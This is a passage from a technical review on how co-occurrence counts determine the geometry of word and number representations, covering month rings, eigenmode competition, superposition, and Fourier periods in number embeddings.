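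[1 + c(time between the words)] × (1 + s₁a₁b₁) × … × (1 + sₘaₘbₘ)

Here c is the seasonal excess over chance. The values a and b are +1 or −1 and give the attributes of the two words, and each s measures how strongly an attribute affects co-occurrence. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the calculation uses PMI, which is close to M* for moderate associations. Theorem 5 of the paper shows that the eigenmodes then separate cleanly into seasonal waves and attributes:

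| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal wave with k cycles a year | 2ᵐ · μₖ | 2 |
| Two-valued attribute of strength s | N · 2ᵐ · β, where β = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)] | 1 |

μₖ is the sum, over the N time differences, of the logarithm of the seasonal factor multiplied by a cosine with k cycles a year. All other eigenvalues are zero, except the one for a constant mode, whose value is the same for every word.

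Consider twelve times of year and two attributes, gender and number (singular or plural), which give 48 words. Let the logarithm of the seasonal factor be 0.8 times a cosine with one cycle a year plus 0.2 times a cosine with two, plus a constant. This makes μ₁ = 4.8 and μ₂ = 1.2. Let s be 0.3 for gender, so that words of the same gender occur together 1.86 times as often as words of opposite gender, and 0.05 for number, which gives a ratio of only 1.11. Leaving out the constant mode, the ranking is:

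| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Dimensions needed to include it |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle a year (cosine and sine) | 19.2 each | 2 |
| Gender | 14.9 | 3 |
| Two cycles a year (cosine and sine) | 4.8 each | 5 |
| Number | 2.4 | 6 |

A model with six dimensions represents everything. With five, it loses the distinction between singular and plural. With four, it also loses half of the two-cycle wave, and the counts do not determine which half because the two halves rank equally. With three, it loses the rest of that wave, so the saddle flattens into a circle. With two, it loses gender and keeps only the circle.

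If s for number rises to 0.15, its eigenvalue rises to 7.3, which is larger than that of the two-cycle wave. A five-dimensional model then keeps only one of the wave's two dimensions, so the seasonal words lose a dimension even though their seasonal statistics have not changed. The number of dimensions a concept receives therefore cannot be predicted from its own counts alone, although its order and basic shape often can.

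Theorem 5 shows that a ring can survive alongside other attributes, but Karkada and colleagues do not estimate the attribute strengths in the theorem from a corpus. Every word in the theorem's invented vocabulary is seasonal and has a gender, whereas real patterns each involve different words, and a single eigenmode of the full table can mix several concepts. When that happens, the months have no exact number of dimensions, and one can only measure how the variance among the twelve words is spread across components.

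### What a lost dimension costs

The bound that Karkada and colleagues proved for reading positions with a linear probe also applies to the error from representing a concept with only r components. On a cycle, the wave that repeats n times accounts for a share (6/π²)/n² of the variance of the positions, which is 61% for the first wave, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The error is the sum of the shares of the omitted waves.

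A wave's strength affects this error only by determining whether the wave is kept, because a probe can compensate for a weak component with a large weight. This holds only when there is no noise, since a large weight would also amplify the noise.

For a concept that varies along D dimensions, such as D = 1 for dates and D = 2 for places, the bound on the squared error as a share of the variance is

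ε² ≤ (6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2]

where V is 2 for a line and π, the area of a disc of radius 1, for a map. For large r the bound falls as r to the power −1/D. The table compares the bound for D = 1 with the error obtained by adding up the missing shares, for a very large number of words:

| Components | Cycles in the fastest wave kept | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.392 | above 1 |
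| 4 | 2 | 0.240 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.110 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.058 | 0.064 |

The bound is useless for the first ring alone but fairly tight from about ten components.

Maps need more dimensions than dates because waves can run in every direction. To reach the same error of 0.110 on a square grid that wraps around at its edges, a model needs all 80 wave components with up to five cycles in any direction. Only the ten sine waves that run exactly north–south or east–west help the probe. The other 70 components take up dimensions because they are at least as strong as the weakest of the useful ones. If counts determine the allocation, models should locate places less precisely than dates for the same number of dimensions.

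The earlier test on the years 1900 to 2020 supports this law but does not test the prediction of how many components the years receive. The team used the r strongest components of the year vectors in an existing embedding. They did not shrink the whole embedding to see which components the years lost.

### When correlated words share dimensions

Neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one feature changes the reading for another, which is called interference. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues analysed superposition with artificial features that were mostly unrelated, and treated interference as noise that the network has to filter out. Prieto and colleagues studied superposition with real words, which are correlated.

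They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common words such as prepositions. Each of about 1.6 million training examples covers 20 lines or paragraphs and records which of the words appear in it. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, squeezes these 10,000 zeros and ones into m numbers. Its reconstruction for word i is

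ReLU(|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ), summed over all other words j

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is the m-dimensional vector for the word, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is the interference. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, the presence of "December" raises the reconstructed value for "Christmas". This usually makes the reconstruction more accurate, because the two words tend to occur together.

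Without the ReLU, the best solution is the m strongest principal components of the data, so eigenvalues again determine how dimensions are divided among words. But common words have an advantage here that they don't have in M*. A word that appears in 10% of the examples has a variance of 0.09, and one that appears in 1% has a variance of 0.01, so errors on the common word add far more to the total error.

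With the ReLU, the result depends on how many dimensions are available relative to the number of features. Prieto and colleagues first trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a ring. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the negative interference within each pair. With twelve, each feature had its own direction at right angles to the others, so the arrangement of the vectors no longer reflected the cycle.

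On the Wikipedia data, the months formed a ring in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. A separate decoder without a ReLU recovered the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), although no month was at right angles to another. In a model with 800 dimensions, such a decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words at a threshold of R² = 0.5, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU to reach that threshold. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably fell short with or without it.

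The team then compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals while increasing m. Both groups were in order when m was small. As m grew, the months became nearly orthogonal and no longer formed a ring, while the numerals were still in order. Prieto and colleagues attribute such differences to the words' frequencies and correlations. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, kept related words grouped at larger m, because sharing dimensions requires smaller weights than giving each word its own dimension.

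This conflicts with what the theory based on M* predicts when dimensions are plentiful. A word-embedding model is trained to make its inner products equal the entries of M*, so extra dimensions add finer waves to the ring but don't remove it. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce each word separately, so extra dimensions eventually destroy the ring. In the autoencoder, a ring therefore indicates that a concept has received few dimensions. The known rings don't show which account is right, because both predict rings when dimensions are scarce, and Gemma 2 2B has over 100 tokens per dimension. Training the same language model at several widths and checking whether the months still form a ring as the width grows would be more informative.

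A word can also have a sensible position when it has received only a small share of the dimensions. The vectors for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames barely reconstruct those words when they appear alone, but the R² exceeds 0.5 in context because related words supply the missing information. Even words with an R² below 0.3 fell into meaningful clusters. An orderly arrangement is therefore poor evidence that the model stores each member of a group accurately.

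Some shapes do not depend on correlations between words. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. A linear probe recovered the positions of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. When the team kept only the directions that represent the coordinates and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%, but removing those directions reduced it to 22%. The task fixed the number of important dimensions at two, one for each coordinate. If a language model needs a quantity for many of its predictions, it might likewise represent that quantity with more dimensions than word counts imply.

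Prieto and colleagues explain how words are arranged when they share dimensions, but they do not predict how many dimensions a concept will receive. They acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when a network shares dimensions constructively and when it filters out interference. They found a ring of months in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list the words seen so far, not to predict the next one.

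### Frequency and clear relations

The link between counts and representations is better documented for facts in language models. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied when a single linear formula can map the subjects of a relation to their objects. For the relation between a country and its capital, for example, the formula would map the representation of "France" to that of "Paris". The formula is o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the subject's representation in a middle layer and o is the representation from which the model predicts the answer. They estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, using a method by Hernandez and colleagues.

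They scored each formula by using it in reverse. They edited one subject's representation so that the formula would predict another subject's object, then counted how often the model gave that object as its answer. For example, the edit might make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar. The fraction of successful edits is called causality.

They compared causality with the number of times that subjects and objects appeared in the same training sequence, for 24 relations. The models were two versions of OLMo, whose training data is public, and GPT-J, for which they used counts from whole documents. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the co-occurrence count, against 0.66 for the frequency of the subject and 0.59 for that of the object. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations above these counts:

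| Model | Average co-occurrences per subject–object pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

For OLMo, the team examined eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations that had passed the threshold scored highly even at early stages, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than how far training has progressed. The relation between a star and its constellation is an exception to the usual link between linearity and accuracy. The two names appear together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B answers 84% of the questions correctly when given five examples, but the causality score is 44%. The model evidently stores many of these facts in a form that one linear formula cannot describe.

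Merullo and colleagues note that their results are correlations, because training new models on altered data would have been too expensive. The results also describe how well a linear formula works, not how many dimensions it needs, and a formula can work perfectly with either two directions or two hundred. When editing representations, the team varied the number of directions in the formula, from none to all, to find a good setting for each relation. They did not examine whether frequent relations need more directions, though the same experiments could be used to test this.

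In theory, frequency should improve clarity even though M* corrects for how common words are, because rare pairs give noisy counts. Chance variation is about 22% of the count for a pair that occurs together 21 times, but about 2% for a pair seen 2,000 times. A pattern that changes co-occurrence by 10% would be hard to detect in the first case and clear in the second. Frequency could therefore affect dimension indirectly, since the finer waves of a concept are weak and need more text to stand out from the noise. But noise in the counts cannot fully explain the thresholds, because the two OLMo models learned from similar text, yet the smaller one needed more than twice as many examples. The smaller model has fewer dimensions to share out, which fits the idea of competition, but it differs in other ways too, and Merullo and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from three models.

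### Measured dimensions in trained models

No study appears to have predicted from a corpus how many dimensions each of several concepts receives and then compared the predictions with a pretrained language model. Researchers have measured dimensions without predicting them. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015), an early example, examined categories of words in a word-embedding model. One direction, estimated from some of the words in a category, captured between 42% and 67% of the length of the other words' vectors on average. Each further direction, up to 25, added relatively little. The first direction probably reflects what the members of a category have in common, so we can infer little from these results about how many dimensions distinguish the members from one another.

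*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) comes closer to counting a concept's dimensions in a language model. An ordinary probe predicts one chosen property, such as the year. Modell's method finds the smooth function of the year that is easiest to read from the representations, then the next easiest that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until further functions can no longer be predicted on new examples. The number of functions found measures how many dimensions of the concept a linear probe can use.

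Modell applied this method to Llama 2-7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. The function of time that was easiest to read was very close to the year. Combinations of the first five functions roughly separated the decades, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on new examples. For places, three functions were much easier to read than the rest, and combinations of the first 32 distinguished many individual states. The functions became easier to read through the first half of the layers, with little change after that.

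Modell chose the five functions for time and the 32 for places for a follow-up analysis. They are not the totals that the method found, so they don't test the decoding law's prediction that maps need many more components. The prompts also contained titles rather than years, so a prediction would need counts of how often each title occurs with other words.

A direct comparison would require a measure of dimension that applies to both counts and models. One candidate is the participation ratio, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the components. It equals 2 for a flat circle. For the months in the earlier example with s = 1, it is 4.8 if the model keeps all eleven components and 3.1 if it keeps only the one-cycle and two-cycle waves. Under the theory, the strongest d modes of the whole table would give a predicted ratio for each concept, and the model's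 vectors would give the actual ratio.

OLMo would suit such a test because its training text is public. Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms in about a day, using 900 processors. The right value for d is less clear, because a transformer's vectors also carry information about context and grammar, and nobody knows how many dimensions remain for the patterns in M*. Comparing how concepts rank would partly avoid this problem. If counts determine the allocation, concepts with a higher predicted participation ratio should also have a higher measured one across plausible values of d.

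## Removing the relevant co-occurrences

The ring of months can be calculated from the 144 entries of M* for pairs of months. When Karkada and colleagues deleted these entries, the months still formed a ring in calendar order. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, which contain enough information to recover the months' positions.

### The edited table

The team started from the table for 25,000 Wikipedia words and set Pᵢⱼ equal to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, including each month paired with itself. This makes the months appear to co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, so their entries in M* are zero. The team left the other roughly 625 million entries unchanged. They then calculated word vectors from the 1,000 strongest eigenmodes of the edited table and found the principal components of the months, again leaving out May.

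The months lay on a circle in the right order. Their Gram matrix also looked very similar to the original month–month entries, although the calculation did not use those entries. The evidence is two plots, with no similarity score.

The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the appendix shows that the team edited the table of co-occurrence counts instead. They deleted no text and did not retrain a language model, so the result applies only to word embeddings calculated from counts. Deleting sentences would also have been a harsher test, because it would remove the months' co-occurrences with other words. For example, deleting "The ski lifts run from December to April" would also remove a co-occurrence of each month with "ski".

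### How other words restore the ring

To illustrate the mechanism, we can add 40 seasonal words to the four-month table from earlier, ten for each of the same four times of year. We assume that only the season matters, so an entry is 1 for two words from the same season, −1 for words from opposite seasons and 0 otherwise. The strongest eigenmodes are a cosine and a sine across all 44 words, each with eigenvalue 22. Setting the 16 month–month entries to zero lowers both eigenvalues only to 21.8, and the months stay in order on a ring with 92% of its original radius.

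The ring survives because each word's entry in an eigenmode φ is a weighted sum over the whole table:

φᵢ = (1/λ) · Σ M*ᵢⱼ φⱼ, summed over all words j

For January, the deletion removes four of the 44 terms. The other 40 still place it close to "ski" and far from "beach". The more seasonal words there are, the less the missing terms matter:

| Seasonal words added to the four months | Strongest eigenvalue after deletion | New negative eigenvalue | Radius of the ring (1 before deletion) |
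|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | −1.2 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 21.8 | −1.8 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 202 | −2.0 | 0.99 |

The negative eigenvalues belong to new modes that cancel the ring in the deleted entries. These modes are weak, so a low-dimensional embedding leaves them out. With enough dimensions to include them, the inner product of one month's word vector and another month's context vector is zero again, as in the edited table. This is why Karkada and colleagues say only that the ring survives at moderate dimension. In this example, however, the word vectors would keep their ring even at full dimension, because their inner products follow |M*|, in which the cancelling modes add to the ring instead of subtracting from it.

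### From seasonal words to a circulant table

Karkada and colleagues turn this idea into a model in which the time of year is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects many words at once. Each word i has a time of year tᵢ at which it is most common. Its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is the same for every word. It is highest at zero, falls off equally on both sides and averages to zero over the year. For example, g could be 0.8 times a cosine with one cycle a year, which would make "ski" 1.8 times as common as usual at its peak and 0.2 times as common half a year later.

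The model assumes that two words appear independently of each other once the time of year is known. Their joint probability is therefore P(i | t) · P(j | t), averaged over the year. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The two that contain a single g average to zero, which leaves

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · [1 + K̃(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K̃(Δ) is the average of g(u) · g(u + Δ) over the year. It depends only on the time between the two words' peaks. For the cosine above, K̃ is 0.32 times a cosine, so words with the same peak occur together 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, and words with opposite peaks 0.68 times as often.

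The PMI of the two words is the logarithm of the bracket, so it depends only on the time between the peaks. If the peaks are evenly spaced around the year, the PMI table for all seasonal words is circulant and its eigenmodes are waves. The months are then twelve of many words on the same ring. The logarithm also adds a two-cycle wave with a negative eigenvalue, about 8% as strong as the main wave in this example, so the model produces some of the negative eigenvalues that complicate the theory.

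Here, translation symmetry is derived rather than assumed, but the derivation requires g to be the same for all words and the peaks to be evenly spaced. Real words are less regular. "Christmas" presumably has a much sharper peak than "beach", and words like "ski" and "snow" occur together more often than their shared season can explain.

### Why 144 entries are too few

In a circulant table of N seasonal words, the eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, and so do the gaps between them, except that each cosine and sine pair shares the same eigenvalue. In the cosine example, the one-cycle wave has an eigenvalue of about 0.16N. The deleted block is a table of the same kind with only twelve words, so the largest eigenvalue it could have contributed is about 0.16 × 12, or 2.

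Two standard theorems limit the effect of the deletion. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue can move by more than the size of the change, which is 2 here. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, an eigenmode can turn by at most roughly the size of the change divided by the gap to the other eigenvalues. A cosine and sine can still rotate into each other, but this only rotates the ring. With 1,200 seasonal words, the eigenvalue is about 197, so the change is about 1% of it. As N grows and the number of deleted entries stays fixed, the effect on the strongest modes shrinks towards zero.

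Karkada and colleagues do not say how many words in Wikipedia are seasonal enough to count towards N, and real words vary in many other ways. Their argument therefore explains why the ring can survive the deletion but does not predict how much the deletion should distort it.

### Tests with helper words

If seasonal words restore the ring, a small table containing only the months and some of these words should be enough to produce it. Karkada and colleagues combined the twelve months with ten strongly seasonal words and again set the month–month entries to zero, which removed 144 of the table's 484 entries. The embeddings still placed the months in order around a circle, this time with May included in the principal components. In the idealised model, the ring would keep about 64% of its original radius with ten evenly spaced seasonal words.

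In the same test, the months came out in the wrong order when the helpers were the number words from "one" to "seventeen", whose association with the months does not vary with the season. With the 100 most seasonal words as helpers, the reconstruction was very good.

The team also varied the number of helpers, H, and measured the error that remained after aligning the reconstruction with the original. For helpers drawn from the 100 most seasonal words, this error fell as 1/√H, so halving it takes four times as many helpers. The error in an average of H independent noisy measurements falls at the same rate, which suggests that each helper provides a separate, imperfect clue about the calendar. Words chosen at random also helped, but the errors were larger and fell more slowly.

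The team chose the seasonal words by comparing every word's vector with the month vectors and keeping the words whose similarity to the months rose and fell most strongly over the year. Among 25,000 words, some would show this pattern by chance, and a table built from them would produce a ring even if no word were truly seasonal. This selection effect cannot explain the improvement with random words or the ring in the full table, for which the team did not select words by their seasonal pattern.

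### What the months' own counts can predict

Before any deletion, the table of month–month counts is enough to predict the ring, as Storan and colleagues showed. After the deletion, this table contains only zeros. The months still form an ordered ring when the remaining words are seasonal words, but not when they are numbers. The same month–month counts can therefore occur with different shapes, so a general prediction also needs the counts that connect the months with other words.

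The ring's survival is consistent with the count-based theory, because the strongest eigenmodes of the whole table barely change. It also rules out a simpler account in which word embeddings get the ring only from passages that mention two months together. It would count against the theory if the calculation from the edited table predicted a ring and training produced none, or if training produced a ring that the calculation did not predict.

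### Deleting sentences and retraining

Researchers had seen the same robustness in word analogies, and in that case they did delete text. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, trained 184 word-embedding models on 156 versions of their corpora. For the relation between countries and capitals, for example, they deleted every sentence that contained a matching pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence with any two words from the relation's vocabulary, which is the closest equivalent to deleting all month pairs. They then tested how often the retrained model completed analogies correctly:

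| Analogy set and corpus | Full text | Matching pairs deleted | Any two words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google set, web text | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% |
| BATS set, web text | 18.3% | 16.2% | 13.3% |
| Google set, Wikipedia | 59.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| BATS set, Wikipedia | 21.7% | 19.3% | 20.3% |

Most of the ability survived, though accuracy fell sharply for some relations. For people and their occupations, the stricter deletion removed about a million sentences of web text and cut accuracy from 45.1% to 12.0%. When Chiang and colleagues replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one of the two words, accuracy recovered to 34.9%. Much of the loss therefore came from having less text about each word rather than from losing the pairs. An experiment that deletes sentences about months would need a similar control.

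Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues use the same kind of argument to explain the result for analogies. In their model, d two-valued attributes define 2ᵈ words. Deleting all pairs that differ only in gender changes 2ᵈ entries, and the size of this change is at most about √(2ᵈ), while the important eigenvalues are of order 2ᵈ. With ten attributes, that is about 32 against 1,000. They also set such pairs to zero in a PMI table from Wikipedia and found little loss of accuracy. In both the model and the Wikipedia table, the deletion added noisy eigenmodes that spoiled the analogies at high embedding dimension.

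### A deletion that should destroy the ring

Removing the ring requires removing the seasonal differences between the months everywhere in the table. One way is to keep the month–month entries at zero and, for every other word, replace its twelve month entries with their average. "Ski" would still be associated with months, but no more with January than with July. This changes about 600,000 entries, a thousandth of the table. All twelve months would then have identical rows and therefore identical vectors.

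Removing the seasonal differences for only the 100 most seasonal words would probably not be enough, since even random words help to restore the order. A graded experiment would remove the differences for more and more words, starting with the most seasonal, and compare the ring's distortion with that predicted from each edited table. Karkada and colleagues report no such experiment.

For word embeddings, the outcome of the complete deletion follows from algebra. Training a language model on text with the seasonal differences removed would be more informative, because the model could also learn the calendar from patterns that pair counts miss. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment on grammar. They estimated how much each training sentence contributed to 15 grammatical abilities in small transformers with about 67 million parameters.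 For each ability, they set aside the sentences that directly contained the construction, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest and retrained from scratch. In every case, accuracy fell more than it did after deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

Deleting 60,000 direct examples, which was tested for five of the abilities, did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence. The same design would suit the months, using three models: one trained without sentences that contain two months, one without the most influential seasonal sentences, and one without a matched random sample. If the explanation based on seasonal words carries over to language models, the second model should have the most distorted ring.

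## Which Fourier periods number frequencies predict

Counts of how often pairs of words occur together predict the ring in which models represent the months. For whole numbers, how often each number occurs is enough to predict Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Researchers first found these periods inside models while studying how models add, and later traced them to the text.

### The periods found in models

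Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition and found that periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out in the Fourier spectrum of its embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520. The same network trained on addition from random weights had no such spikes and got 94.4% of test problems right, compared with 99.7% for the fine-tuned model. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained from random weights. When the team gave it fixed pre-trained embeddings and trained the rest of the model from random weights, it reached 100% in all five runs.

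The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J has this formula for a number a:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), cos(2πa/T₂), sin(2πa/T₂), …]

C is a matrix of fitted coefficients, and each T is one of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They chose the first three from the spectrum of the representations of 360 numbers after the model's first layer. They used 360 numbers rather than 361 because 360 has more divisors. With 361 numbers, the spike at period 2 disappeared.

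The Fourier transform of N numbers measures only the frequencies k/N. These include exactly 1/2 when N is 360, but when N is 361, 1/2 falls halfway between 180/361 and 181/361. A pure alternation between odd and even numbers has only about 40% of its full power at each of those two frequencies, and the rest spreads further out. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this sensitivity to the length of the list a limitation and rely on other evidence that the model uses period 2. A list of 360 numbers would also have shown any components with periods 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 as clean spikes, but they report none.

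### The same spikes in a list of counts

Fu and colleagues found the spikes in a much wider range of systems: transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older word-embedding methods GloVe and FastText. The number tokens' frequencies in the corpus have the same spikes.

They also tested whether number frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes. They replaced every number token in the training text with a random draw from the corpus's overall number frequencies, so that "a dozen is 12" might become "a dozen is 100". Each number stayed as common as before, but the surrounding text no longer helped predict which number would appear. A transformer with about 300 million parameters, trained on this text, developed almost the same spikes as one trained on the original.

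Number frequencies may also explain why Zhou and colleagues found no spikes after training on addition alone. Their problems covered all pairs of numbers from 0 to 260, so round numbers were no more common than others. Spikes can also come from how the tokeniser splits long numbers, as they did when Fu and colleagues trained on sums of numbers with up to nine digits.

### Why round numbers give these periods

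Suppose that every number from 0 to 999 is equally common, except that each multiple of 10 has one extra occurrence. The equal part contributes nothing to any spike. At period 10, the exponential in the transform makes one full turn every ten steps, so it equals 1 at every multiple of 10. There are 100 such multiples, and the extra occurrences therefore add 100. (This leaves out the factor 1/√N, which scales all frequencies equally.)

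The exponential also equals 1 at every multiple of 10 if it makes two, three, four or five turns in ten steps, so periods 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 also gain 100 each. At all other frequencies, the 100 terms point in evenly spread directions and cancel.

An extra occurrence at each multiple of 5 adds 200 at periods 5 and 2.5. It adds nothing at period 10, where the exponential is +1 for numbers ending in 0 and −1 for numbers ending in 5. The same method works for other preferences:

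| One extra occurrence at each | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 3.33 | Period 2.5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple of 5 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Even number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Multiple of 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The multiples of 100 also add 10 at 45 other frequencies. A preference for multiples of 10 is enough to produce a spike at period 2, so the spike isn't evidence that writers prefer even numbers or that a model distinguishes odd from even.

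In real text, the extra occurrences are unequal, since 10 gets more of them than 990 does. They still add up fully at the five periods but no longer cancel at neighbouring frequencies, so the spikes are wider.

If only multiples of 10 and 5 are special, the calculation predicts a spike at period 3.33 as high as those at 10 and 2. The embeddings do not seem to have one, since Zhou and colleagues do not list it. Their 521 numbers do not divide evenly into tens, which lowers some spikes, but it lowers those at periods 2 and 2.5 more than the one at 3.33. The embeddings probably encode something besides roundness. For example, arranging the last digits in a ring would add power only at period 10, and separating odd from even numbers would add power only at period 2.

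### Round numbers in real text

Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) measured the preference for round numbers directly in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*. They extracted 1.7 million numbers from the 100-million-word British National Corpus. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times.

They also modelled how a number's frequency depends on its size and on six kinds of roundness. Being a multiple of 10 multiplied the expected frequency by about 12, while being a multiple of 5 raised it by only about 6%, an effect that may be zero. Some numbers ending in 5, such as 25 and 75, were common instead because they are simple multiples of a quarter of 100. By the calculation above, most of the spikes should therefore come from the multiples of 10, with the spikes at periods 5 and 2.5 somewhat higher than the rest.

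The sizes of these effects do not carry over to numbers below 1,000. The model covers numbers up to a million, most of which rarely or never occur in the corpus. In the corpus, 100 is about 23 times as common as the average of its two neighbours, and for 1,000 the ratio is about 59. But 100 is round in all six ways, so multiplying the six effects would make it about 20 million times as common as an ordinary number of its size.

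Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira, in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, also found that the preference grows as numbers get larger. In December 2004, they used a search engine to count the web pages containing each number n. The count fell roughly as n^−0.5 for powers of 10 and as n^−1.3 for numbers not ending in 0.

They also report that the counts for similar-sized numbers not ending in 0 vary by about 10% of their average, which is enough to estimate how strong a preference must be to show up in a spectrum. If the 900 such numbers below 1,000 varied randomly by 10% around an average of 1, they would typically add about √900 × 0.1 = 3 at any frequency. Making the multiples of 10 10% more common would add 10 at each of the five periods. Even a slight preference for round numbers should therefore produce visible spikes. The real preference is much stronger, so it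 is not surprising that Fu and colleagues found spikes everywhere.

Other popular numbers have little effect on the spectrum. Dorogovtsev and colleagues found 777 on 1.65 times as many pages as its neighbours, but extra occurrences of a single number add the same amount at every Fourier frequency, so they create no spike.

People use round numbers partly to approximate. Winter, Woodin and Lorson's *Rounding and magnitude* gives the example of describing a meeting as having "200 people", which is acceptable if the true number was 197 or 204. Packs of ten and tenth anniversaries also make round numbers more frequent. The periods thus reflect the habit of counting in tens, and they can appear in a corpus that contains no arithmetic.

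These studies counted whole numbers, and most included both numerals and number words. Language models learn from tokens, and pieces of longer numbers add to the counts of shorter ones, so the exact heights of the spikes depend on the tokeniser.

### How frequencies enter the embeddings

The experiment with random numbers shows that a model learns the spikes from number frequencies. We can show why for the models that Fu and colleagues trained, which use the same vector e(n) to represent token n in the input and to predict it. The score for token n is the inner product of e(n) with h, the network's final representation, and the predicted probability is proportional to the exponential of the score.

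In the randomised text, the best prediction of which number comes next is always p(n), its share of all number tokens. The model can make this prediction only if

e(n) · h = log p(n) + constant

Now take the Fourier transform of both sides. The constant disappears at every frequency except zero, which leaves F(ν) · h = L(ν), where L is the transform of log p(n). An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

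|F(ν)| ≥ |L(ν)| / |h|

A spike in the log-frequencies therefore sets a minimum for the embeddings' power at the same period. The argument assumes that the model has learned the frequencies accurately and has no separate adjustment for each token's score. It does not apply to models with different input and output vectors, which could store the frequencies only in the output vectors.

The theory based on M* predicts no spikes for this text, because every number now occurs near any given word exactly as often as its own frequency implies. The ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence is then the same for all numbers, so their rows in M* are identical and their vectors should be too. The transformer still had spikes, because it must learn how common each number is, and M* removes that information.

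### What co-occurrence would have to add

In ordinary text, co-occurrence could also contribute to the spikes, but not if it merely fades with numerical distance. For the numbers 0 to 99 and an exponential kernel that falls to 37% over 50 numbers (s = 1 in the earlier formulas), the strongest component of the resulting bent line has a squared amplitude of 0.39. A wave of period 10, which makes ten cycles over this range, has a squared amplitude of about 0.002, or 190 times smaller. Waves with nine and eleven cycles have squared amplitudes of 0.0025 and 0.0017, so period 10 does not stand out.

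A spike appears only if numbers that differ by 10, 20 or 30 occur together more often than the smooth kernel implies. Suppose this excess raises M* by b for every pair of numbers with the same last digit. If the 100 numbers are treated as a closed cycle to simplify the calculation, the eigenvalues for periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 each increase by 10b. The smooth kernel alone gives period 10 an eigenvalue of about 0.10. With b = 0.1, this rises to 1.1, about ten times the values for neighbouring periods. If a pair would otherwise occur together at the chance rate, b = 0.1 means the pair occurs together only about 10% more often. Lists of prices such as 20, 30 and 40 might have this effect.

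This alone would not produce a ring. If only pairs with the same last digit co-occur more often, a number ending in 3 is as close to one ending in 4 as to one ending in 8, apart from the effect of the smooth kernel. The last digits then form ten equally spaced groups. For a ring of period 10 to dominate, the extra co-occurrence must fall off gradually as the difference between two numbers moves away from a multiple of 10, so that pairs differing by 9 or 11 also gain more than pairs differing by 5.

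Dorogovtsev and colleagues listed how numbers co-occur on web pages as an open question. Fu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They calculated embeddings from a table of positive PMI (PMI with negative values replaced by zero) and found clear spikes. PMI corrects for frequency, so this suggests that co-occurrence itself has these periods. But PMI is noisier for rare numbers than for common ones, and this noise could reintroduce the effect of frequency. None of the studies described here reports the average M* for each difference between two numbers, which would show whether there is a bump at a difference of 10.

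### The line and the circles of the helix

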